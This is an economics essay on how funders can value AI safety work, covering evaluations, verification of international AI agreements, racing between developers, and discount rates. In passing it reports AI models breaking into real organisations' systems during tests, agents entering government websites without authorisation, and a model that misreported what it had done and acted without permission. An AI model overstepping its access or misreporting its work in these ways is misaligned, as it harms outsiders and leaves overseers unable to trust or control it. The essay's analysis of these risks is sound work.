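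Keeping test tasks secret can keep an evaluation useful for longer. Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the tasks in current use and publishing how testers choose, check and retire them. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants CAISI, the American testing centre he helped set up, to publish a set of its tests. He compares them to encryption methods, which remain secure although everyone can study them. The comparison works well for testing methods but less well for tasks, because developers can train models to pass published tasks.

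A test result can also go out of date while the test is still good, because the system changes. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for micro1. They estimate that a measurement of its reliability became too uncertain to be useful after about five weeks, though they call the figure imprecise.

They give a formula for how often to test, which in its simplest form is:

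*weeks between tests = √(2 × cost of a test ÷ weekly growth in losses from relying on old results)*

If a test costs $8,000 and the weekly losses from relying on old results grow by $1,000 for each week since the last test, testing every four weeks costs the least overall. Tests and losses then average $2,000 a week each, or $4,000 in total. Testing every two weeks or every eight weeks would bring the total to $5,000 a week.

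### What testing costs

METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. The runs could finish in about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. If the evaluation delays a release by two weeks, and each week costs $50 million, the test's value in the release example falls from $610 million to $510 million.

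Comparing AI models by how much they help people is expensive too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, each participant spent eight hours speeding up a program with help from one of two AI models. People using the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older one achieved in eight. Each additional participant in such a study requires another day of a skilled person's time.

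The cost grows as models improve, because the tasks have to get longer. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 30 new 40-hour tasks at $150 an hour, it would cost $540,000. METR (2026) reports a long-run trend of time horizons doubling about every seven months. If task length had to keep pace, the same exercise would cost about $1.8 million a year later. The extra working time raises the cost far more than the pay premium that Esposito and Zhang found.

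A test can also do harm by giving false assurance. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, so that without a test the developer would hold it back. Believing that its test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, the developer releases a model that passes. If the test really catches only 10 per cent, this policy loses $180 million on average, and having no test would have been better. Misreading results has the same effect. The interviewing agent's improvement almost disappeared from the raw scores when a second, much stricter reviewer joined.

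More testing reduces the chance of missing something, but a developer has to stop at some point. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a way to decide when. Their procedure gives an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, and they tried it on records of coding agents at work. It improves on a standard method called Good-Turing estimation, which calculates this chance from the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the Good-Turing estimate is about a 1.2 per cent chance that the next run will show a new one. Neither method measures how much damage a new failure would do, so a developer worried about rare disasters still needs other evidence.

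Some tests in 2026 harmed outsiders. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems. Several of these break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three affected organisations. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the damage averaged $10 million per organisation, the accidents would have added about $213 to the cost of each run.

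That cost is an externality, so a funder should include the expected damage in the price of a testing programme, along with the cost of containing the models properly. Containment is worth paying for separately because the most capable models most need testing and are also the most likely to cause an accident.

### When developers ignore the results

A developer may release a model despite a warning, and doing so can be profitable when others bear most of the harm. In the release example, suppose the developer would pay only $4 billion of the $20 billion loss. Releasing a flagged model would then earn it about $220 million on average, so it would ignore the flag. The test would add nothing, although it could have been worth $610 million to society.

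A funder can multiply the test's value by the chance that the developer will act on the result. If that chance is 50 per cent, the test is worth $305 million. The chance is hard to estimate, but developers have sometimes changed their plans after a test.

The clearest case from 2026 is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company withdrew it after internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

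This account comes from OpenAI, which was under public pressure after its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, so the tests may not have been the only reason it held the model back. But they did identify two specific faults for OpenAI to work on. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that the company had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. Holding a model back may therefore have delayed OpenAI's gain from a release by weeks rather than eliminating it. A developer that loses so little by waiting should be willing to hold a model back on weaker evidence.

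Some delays are not evidence that testing works. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety problem had prompted the decision, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay therefore can't be credited to a test. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. A test that informed the decision on whether to extend it would have value under this criterion.

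Earlier results are easier to act on. Taylor, who now runs an AI company, compares most testing of advanced AI to inspecting a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when the maker learns that the chip failed but not why. Chip makers measure at every step, while they can still correct the fault. For the same reason, Taylor wants government evaluators to work alongside developers' engineers.

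Results must also reach the people making the decisions. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report because it considered the material proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The full evidence could still improve Anthropic's decisions, but a legislator who reads the published version sees much less of it.

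Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has proposed that government agencies or licensed testers examine models before release, and that regulators be able to block any whose risks are unacceptable. In the release example, a regulator who counted everyone's gains and losses would hold back flagged models and so recover the full $610 million. One who counted only the possible harm would block every model and lose the $0.9 billion that releasing without a test was worth. The regulator would also need compliance verification to check that the developer released the same model it submitted for testing.

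## The case for judging verification by the agreements it permits

Blocking a dangerous model achieves little if its developer can release it in secret or a rival abroad builds the same thing. Compliance verification addresses both problems, but a funder who counted only output would see a cost and no benefit, because the benefit comes from what rivals agree to do once they can check on each other.

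Suppose two states are each deciding whether to hold back a risky AI programme. The table shows one state's gains in billions of dollars.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 13 | 4 |

Each state does better by going ahead, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go ahead and gain $4 billion each, although they could have had $10 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because either state can gain another $3 billion by secretly breaking its promise.

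Now suppose inspectors might find a secret programme early, and that the honest state would respond by going ahead too. A cheat gains $4 billion if the inspectors find the programme and $13 billion if they don't. If they find one secret programme in three, cheating brings $10 billion on average, the same as keeping the promise. If they find more than that, cheating brings less on average than keeping the promise.

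The inspectors must catch a much larger share of cheats when successful cheating is worth more. If it were worth $40 billion, perhaps because it brought a decisive military advantage, they would have to catch more than five cheats in six. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect states to demand robust checks for this reason before any major agreement on AI. They add that speed also matters, because even an impatient state will cooperate if its rival can quickly discover and respond to a violation.

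A funder can put the value of verification capacity into a formula:

*value = rise in the chance of a kept agreement × benefit of the agreement − cost of the capacity − cost of the secrets it exposes*

An agreement has to be both signed and kept. Suppose that without verification capacity, two states have a 10 per cent chance of signing and, if they sign, a 50 per cent chance of complying, so the chance of a kept agreement is 5 per cent. With the capacity, those chances are 20 and 90 per cent, so the chance of a kept agreement is 18 per cent. If a kept agreement benefits the two states by $12 billion, the increase of 13 percentage points makes the capacity worth about $1.6 billion before costs.

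Some agreements don't depend on verification research, so the research deserves no credit for them. The naval powers of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because they thought nobody could build a fleet in secret. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without a system of verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. Harack and colleagues think AI could have high strategic value, which would put it closer to the chemical case.

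The benefit in the formula must also include effects on people outside the agreement. Two developers that agree to slow down may be preventing a disaster, or they may just be avoiding competition. Some critics of proposals to slow AI warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A funder should therefore subtract from the benefit what customers lose when better products arrive later or cost more.

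### Developers that hide their progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking AI firms will slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Firms that "pace" advance together exactly as fast as the threshold rises and run no risk.

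A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a rate β. Two cutoffs then determine what happens, where *g* is the speed of the safety threshold as a share of full speed:

*pacing can last if danger ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)*

*racing cannot last if danger > (1 − g) × α*

As an invented example, suppose a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit by 30 per cent a year, its rival's full-speed progress lowers it by 25 per cent a year, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. Each firm's profit grows at 5 per cent a year if both race, and at 2.5 per cent if both pace themselves to the threshold. If the yearly danger is less than the 2.5 points of extra growth, both firms prefer racing together, so no agreement to pace will hold.

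A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up much more by slowing down. It loses half of its 30 per cent growth, so it will slow down alone only if the danger is above 15 per cent a year. Between 2.5 and 15 per cent, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but each will do so only if the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm can now race in secret and build up a lead before its rival notices. With the same invented figures and a discount rate of 10 per cent, their formulas give these results:

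| Yearly danger while AI is ahead of safety | What firms do if they can see each other's progress | Longest concealment at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race | None |
| 3% | Race or pace | About 6 months |
| 5% | Race or pace | About 2 years 7 months |
| 10% | Race or pace | About 9 years |
| 20% | Pace | Any length |

At a danger of 3 per cent, two firms that hide their models for a year cannot keep an agreement to pace, but they could if outsiders reported on their progress every three months. At 1 per cent, the same reports would make no difference. Verification is most useful at intermediate levels of danger, where both firms want the agreement but concealment would break it. Even there, it makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because the firms can still keep racing.

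The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so the public may want a slower pace at levels of danger where the firms prefer to race. In that case the firms will not voluntarily agree to slow down, and verification would instead be useful for enforcing a legal limit.

The model also gives a reason to build the capacity early. AI that is already ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause. At a danger of 3 per cent, two evenly matched firms would stop and wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 15 months. If it took longer, they would keep racing, and there would be no agreement to verify.

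Fudenberg and Koh assume that there are only two firms and that both know how great the danger is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and a third developer outside the agreement could cause the disaster by itself, as in the earlier case where safety depends on the weakest effort.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Developers and their staff began asking for this kind of agreement in 2026. In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. In September, Amodei called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, leaders including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

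A chief executive's public support does not bind the company. When the danger is in the middle range, a developer could gain by endorsing a slower pace and then racing in private. The letter's request for tools addresses that problem, because a developer can rely on its rivals' promises only if someone can check them.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers commit to letting in "embedded evaluators", outsiders such as METR who follow a company's research from the inside. This would shorten the time a developer could race unnoticed. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that such access is possible, though the company kept key evidence out of the published report.

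A rival may not need that evidence. It would be enough for METR to announce whether Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace, as long as Anthropic let METR see everything relevant and the rival trusted METR's judgement. But measuring progress at one company does little for an agreement if the other companies don't give any evaluator access.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run by six weeks did not depend on any check of its competitors. Developers will probably make few such sacrifices while their rivals keep going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leading firm would be only about 1.5 per cent worse off if it slowed down until its rival caught up, while the rival raced throughout. Even that small loss is enough to make the leader race.

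### Which agreements states could check

Harack and colleagues looked for agreements that states could verify even under difficult conditions. They assumed that a developer could train one large model across many small data centres, that better algorithms would quickly make each chip more useful, and that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They reached these judgements about what states could verify:

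| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
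| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The first three resemble agreements that states have made before. The political limits arise because a state that hands over chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Pooling resources is easier to verify, because the members of a shared institution can usually see what it does with their contributions.

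Agreements about emergencies are harder because states do not reliably report their own accidents. The Soviet Union, for example, tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret. A shared mechanism for shutting down dangerous AI systems could also become a weapon if an enemy gained control of it.

Investment makes the most difference to rules about data centres. Suppose two states agree to ban certain data from the training of large models. Inspectors first confirm what hardware each data centre contains, then leave cameras and other sensors to detect tampering. Before each training run, the developer submits a plan that lists the data, the algorithm and the settings. A facility that both states trust checks the plan in private and issues a licence that unlocks the chips. Afterwards, the states can check a record of the run to confirm that the approved plan produced the finished model, and test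 the model itself.

Checking only after training is simpler and gives inspectors more evidence, but a state could finish building a forbidden model before anyone found out. Checks during training could catch the violation sooner, but they would have to be fast and automatic, and they might slow the developer down.

The states also need records that neither side can forge. Confidential computing on recent AI chips can provide them, so an agreement could start with hardware already on sale. The states could instead put separate devices on the network that connects the machines. These devices could use older, simpler chips that both states can inspect or make together, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. Adding new features to the AI chips would take several years, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced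 chip without destroying it.

They estimate that a crash programme could make a small number of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more computing power would take one to three years of intense work. The cost of installing the network devices on a large scale is still unknown, so a funder would have to guess at that part of the formula.

These estimates are informed judgements about a system that nobody has built. Both designs rely on the neutral data centre described earlier, and Harack and colleagues say it is not yet fully clear that one is possible. A funder should therefore read the "yes" for data centres as a good chance of success. It would be sensible to fund a prototype of the neutral centre early, because if it failed, the funder could avoid paying for equipment that depends on such a centre.

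### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Harack and colleagues credit these inspections with making trade in civil nuclear technology easier, by assuring suppliers that their exports will not help to build a bomb. Under the agreement criterion, the benefits of the inspections include the trade they make possible as well as the weapons they prevent.

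Nuclear inspections have never provided certainty. In 1988 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. He conceded that no verification is perfect but argued that the treaty's provisions would "get the job done". An imperfect check can work by making cheating a bad bet, as it did for the two states discussed earlier when inspectors caught more than one secret programme in three.

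Nuclear inspectors also plan their visits around "break-out time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. The equivalent for AI is the time a state would need to train a forbidden model in secret. Better algorithms shorten that time, so inspections that were frequent enough when the states signed the agreement could be too infrequent a few years later.

The comparison works best for AI chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and watch. It works less well for what the chips do, because someone who walks through a data centre cannot tell whether the machines are designing medicines or weapons. A model is also much easier to copy than a warhead. Once copies have spread, people can modify them with little computing power, so inspecting large data centres will not catch every modified copy.

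AI may be easier to inspect in one respect. Harack (2026) points out that human inspectors see and remember more than they need to. With checking software, both sides can read the code in advance and confirm that it will keep and transmit only the result.

### The secrets an inspection exposes

Inspectors who measure a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can still learn what data it is processing, even when the chip uses confidential computing. Measuring average power use over a longer period does not carry the same risk, but inspectors learn less from it.

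Location can be a secret too. Harack and colleagues consider putting military AI in shipping containers that send proof of compliance from places the inspectors do not know. The other side might find the containers by setting off a small earthquake and timing when each container's sensors register it. Less sensitive sensors would help prevent this, but they might miss some tampering.

Better evidence therefore tends to raise both the first and last terms of the formula. A state can choose a blunter rule to protect its secrets. For example, it could agree to connect its chips only in small groups, which would make very large models more expensive to train. Inspectors could confirm this without learning what the chips were doing, but the rule would also hamper harmless work. A rule requiring review of each training plan would hamper such work less but expose more of the state's secrets.

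Some disputes may need human judgement, but human assessors will remember any secrets they see. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could examine the secret material at a neutral site and send out only a yes or a no. In extreme cases the assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which the researchers consider unworkable in most circumstances.

Experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could yet withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, and a centre that held the secrets of two great powers would be an obvious target. The harm from exposed secrets may be small for an agreement about commercial models, but it could outweigh everything else in the formula for one about military AI. That is a good reason to try the tools on commercial models first.

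### When politics is the obstacle

If a government wants to race and expects to win, better inspection will not persuade it to sign an agreement to stop. In that case, even excellent verification technology does not raise the chance that an agreement is made and kept. Harack and colleagues accept that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to install verification equipment. They expect rules on AI weapons to remain politically difficult even if the tools improve.

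They also argue that better tools can change what is politically possible. New ways of verifying missiles, developed towards the end of the Cold War, gave negotiators more options and helped make the INF Treaty possible. This is fair evidence that verification can matter, but relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving in the same years, so inspection technology was only part of the reason for the treaty.

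A funder can look for signs of what is blocking an agreement. A government that says it would accept a limit if it could be sure its rival had done the same is a promising partner. If a government rejects the limit itself, funding inspection equipment will probably achieve little for now.

Detecting a violation is also useless if nobody responds. States could build part of the penalty into the agreement by moving some of their computing power to data centres in neutral countries. A state that left the agreement would risk losing the use of those machines. But states would have to accept that risk when they signed, which could make the agreement harder to reach.

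Some preparation for verification costs little, even if no agreement follows. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons, so that future inspectors could visit a data centre without seeing the weapons. Moving a data centre later would cost far more than choosing a different site now.

### Capacity that waits for an agreement

Verification equipment may go unused for years. Engineers worked on ways to verify nuclear arms agreements for many years before negotiators used the results in the INF Treaty. An auditor during that time would have found no agreement that the work had produced.

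Waiting for an AI treaty before starting work on verification would be risky. If a serious accident made governments willing to sign, their willingness might fade within months, while a sturdy verification system would take one to three years to build. However, equipment that a state installs too early may suit the wrong agreement or an old generation of chips. Designs, prototypes and trained staff would still shorten the delay, and they are cheaper to maintain than equipment in every data centre.

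The same tools can be useful without a treaty. Today, outside auditors can usually only send questions to a model and read its answers. Harack argues that confidential computing would let them examine the training data and the model's internal workings without being able to copy either. A developer could prove that its training data contained no dangerous knowledge, and customers could confirm which model was answering them.

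Those uses lower the net cost of being ready for an agreement and give private companies a reason to pay for some of the work. A public funder would then do better to pay for what only rival states need, such as the neutral data centre and network devices that both sides can trust.

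## How much the time horizon matters

Verification equipment would bring its benefits late if it went unused for decades until a treaty was signed, and so would safety research that mainly protects people not yet born. Discounting may reduce these benefits to almost nothing, which is the usual argument for judging long-term work by a separate criterion.

| When a benefit of $1 billion arrives | Worth today at 3% | Worth today at 7% |
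|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $744 million | $508 million |
| In 50 years | $228 million | $34 million |
| In 100 years | $52 million | $1.2 million |

A funder who discounts at 7 per cent a year would pay at most $1.2 million today to prevent $1 billion of damage a century from now, because $1.2 million invested at 7 per cent would grow to about $1 billion by then, enough to repair the damage. This reasoning is fair for a flooded factory if somebody leaves the money invested for the whole century, but it fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to compensate.

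### Where a discount rate comes from

Economists often build the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician:

*r = d + h × g*

Here *d* is pure time preference, the rate at which people discount later wellbeing simply because it is later. The variable *g* is growth in consumption per person, and *h* measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *h* is 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra pound about a third as much as before.

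With *d* at 0.5 per cent, *h* at 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3.5 per cent, of which growth contributes 3 percentage points. Over a century, pure time preference (*d*) alone would reduce the value of a benefit by about 39 per cent, and the growth term alone by about 95 per cent. A funder who cares equally about every generation would therefore still discount distant money heavily, because later people will probably be richer.

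If AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, the same formula would give a discount rate of 15.5 per cent. A benefit of $1 billion in 20 years would then be worth $56 million today instead of $503 million, which seems to make nearly all long-term spending pointless.

Saving lives is different, because growth also raises what people would pay to stay alive. Surveys suggest that Americans value an extra year of life at about six times average yearly consumption, according to *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online summary and extension of a 2024 paper by Charles Jones. Suppose that is right today and *h* is 1.5. After ten years of 10 per cent growth, people would consume 2.6 times as much, and the money value of a year of life would be about 4.7 times what it is now. Discounting at 15.5 per cent a year would divide that future value by about 4.2, so a year of life saved then would be worth slightly more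 than one saved today.

At a discount rate of 15.5 per cent a year, a fixed benefit of $1 billion that arrives in ten years is worth $237 million today. As economic growth makes people richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, but they have more to lose by dying. An analyst who discounts at 15.5 per cent but keeps today's value of a life counts only the first effect, and will badly undervalue safety.

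### Rates that fall over time

Nobody knows what growth or interest rates will be in a century. Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower discount rates for later benefits.

Suppose 3 and 7 per cent are equally likely to be the right discount rate for the whole century. A benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is then worth either $52 million or $1.2 million today, which averages about $27 million. Discounting at the average rate of 5 per cent would give only $7.6 million. The single rate that gives the correct average is 4.8 per cent for a benefit in 10 years, 4.1 per cent in 50 years and 3.7 per cent in 100 years. The rate falls because the 7 per cent case contributes a shrinking share of the average, and almost nothing by year 100.

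Christian Gollier pointed out that if an analyst instead averages what today's money would grow to, the high rate dominates, and the single rate that would produce the same average rises over time. He and Weitzman resolved this puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). Once the analyst allows for how much an extra pound would be worth to people in each case, both methods give a rate that falls towards the lowest possible one. This result requires lasting uncertainty, because the highs and lows would largely cancel out if rates only fluctuated from year to year.

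British rules already include falling rates. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate for short-term projects at 3.5 per cent after inflation. The Treasury calculates this figure slightly differently from the example above, as *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* explains. The Treasury sets *h* at 1, so growth contributes 2 per cent. Pure time preference adds 0.5 per cent, and the remaining 1 per cent is an allowance for catastrophes and other risks that project appraisals normally leave out.

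HM Treasury lowers its discount rate from 3.5 per cent to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75, and to 2.5 per cent after that. A benefit of $1 billion in a century is worth about $51 million today on this schedule, compared with $32 million at a constant 3.5 per cent. Since 2018 the Treasury has counted nothing beyond 125 years. This limit removes less than 4 per cent of the present value of a benefit that stays the same every year for ever.

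Some people still think these rates are too high. Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* reports complaints that the rate "unfairly undermines" schemes whose benefits are far in the future. HM Treasury agreed to review the rate in its *Green Book Review 2025*, and Freeman and Groom completed the technical work, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), on 30 June. The Treasury has published its response on the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* page, so analysts should check for newer rates before using the ones above.

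In the United States, President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget in January 2025 to bring back its 2003 guidance. Under that guidance, agencies should show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent, and may add a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. Both countries account for the long term by adjusting the rate within the cost-benefit test, and neither has needed a separate criterion.

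### When the danger is close

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within years. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent cuts the present value of a benefit that arrives in ten years by about a third, compared with 98 per cent for one that arrives in a century. Estimates of AI risk often differ tenfold or more, so the discount rate is rarely the most uncertain number in the calculation.

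Preventing a catastrophe soon would also benefit people long afterwards, and the value of those later benefits depends heavily on the discount rate. If survival in ten years' time secured benefits of $1 billion a year for ever, they would be worth about $25 billion today at 3 per cent and $7 billion at 7 per cent, so the project would be worth billions at either rate. Shulman and Thornley's programme passed its test at 7 per cent with most of the benefits going to people already alive.

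Forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to be this dangerous vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Even for a danger in 2047, raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent only about halves the value of preventing it.

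The date when the danger arrives has a larger effect on which research is worth funding. Suppose one project takes two years and would avert $100 million of expected damage, while another takes eight years and would avert $300 million. Each project helps only if it finishes before the danger arrives. If the first is sure to finish in time, the second is better only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the danger takes at least eight years to arrive. To choose between them, a funder needs a forecast of when the danger will arrive much more than a discount rate.

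Discounting matters more when a safety measure delays AI, because the delay also postpones the gains. *'The AI Dilemma'* considers a six-month pause before deploying AI that would bring 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In the cases tested, the pause raises welfare only if people keep gaining a good deal from extra consumption as they get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. The effects range from a loss of about 0.4 per cent of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27 per cent.

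These calculations are rough, but they show that the discount rate still matters for some decisions even when the danger is near. It matters little when a funder spends money on research, and more when improving safety means slowing progress. The post's author later found a coding error in a separate table on the best length of pause, and the corrected code favours pausing in some cases.

### Using the last months well

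In a second 2026 paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan examines, among other questions, how a developer could improve safety without slowing down. Gan, who also wrote the study of racing laboratories described earlier, models a single laboratory during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. Gan cites forecasts that put the period's median length between 9 and 18 months, and uses 18.

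The laboratory divides its computing power among three uses. At first, 50 per cent goes to research on more capable AI, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers all later danger:

*monthly danger = (risk from AI in use + risk per advance × pace of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)*

Each unit of knowledge reduces later danger by the same proportion, and about 0.69 units halves it. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

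The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the main scenario that chance is 75 per cent, and three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the rise in capability. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical safety method that halves all hazard after its discovery.

| When the laboratory finds the method | Chance of catastrophe |
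|---|---|
| Never | 75% |
| Halfway from the first capability level to the last | 58% |
| At the start | 50% |

Early work protects more because more of the danger still lies ahead. It also takes less service away from customers. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months and the models improve tenfold, so a given share of the computing power provides far less service at the start than at the end.

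Gan then supposes that a regulator will let customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services, measured at the takeoff period's average. If the laboratory spreads this loss evenly over the period, safety's share of computing power rises from 5 to about 15 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and cuts that to 5 per cent by the halfway point, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Customers lose the same amount in both cases and no new capability is delayed, so the further seven-point reduction in risk comes from timing alone.

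Gan also runs the model with lower starting risks. The early plan reduces a risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent, and a risk of 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. All these results depend on assumed risks, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 75 per cent is the same scenario figure that Gan uses in his racing model. He sets the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a stricter safety regime would lower the risk to 40 per cent, and he treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start.

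The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If a quarter of the final monthly risk from AI in use continued afterwards, falling only as safety knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe would be about 96 per cent with the original shares and 85 per cent with the steady plan. If all of it continued, the chance would be 99 per cent even with the steady plan. Good timing looks powerful over a short horizon partly because the model excludes any danger after month 18.

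A laboratory sometimes loses less by taking computing power from capability research than by taking it from customers. If it halved the share it gives to capability research, it would finish about four months late, and safety knowledge would have longer to grow. Gan finds that, compared with a small sacrifice by customers, the laboratory loses less this way when capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research alone could be below 64 per cent.

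### Growth as a way through

Slowing down has a danger of its own if the present state of the world is already unsafe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish "state risk", which comes from having a dangerous technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing a new one. Gan uses the same division. Total state risk depends on how long each stage lasts:

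*total state risk = yearly risk at each level of technology × years spent there, added over all levels*

Suppose a stage of technological development carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5 per cent. If technology stayed at that stage for ever, catastrophe would eventually be certain, however small the yearly risk.

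Faster progress helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth could create one. Poor societies accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. As they grow richer, they can give up some consumption for safety and have more to lose. Risk therefore rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their example, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and rises for roughly 25 years before declining. Humanity's chance of surviving for good in this example is 65 per cent, and suddenly gaining ten years' worth of progress would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

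Thorstad's doubts about this argument concern an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, in which the risk came from consumption instead of technology, as the *Summary* notes. The 2024 model addresses this by treating technology as a source of risk. But it assumes that society can offset the added danger by spending the gains from each advance on safety. If society can't, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

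The argument also depends on someone choosing safety once it becomes affordable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who sets the best policy, and they accept that bad policy could reverse their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI running the economy might underestimate the danger and never take the necessary precautions if its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk.

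With transition risk, speed may not help at all. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Running many at once may make each one more dangerous, in which case faster growth adds risk. The safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists, according to a passage from the newer text reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of that version that the safest rate "may easily be high".

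The result for state risk applies when every technology that affects the danger advances together, including the protective ones, so none of this is an argument for speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress, and many research grants would qualify.

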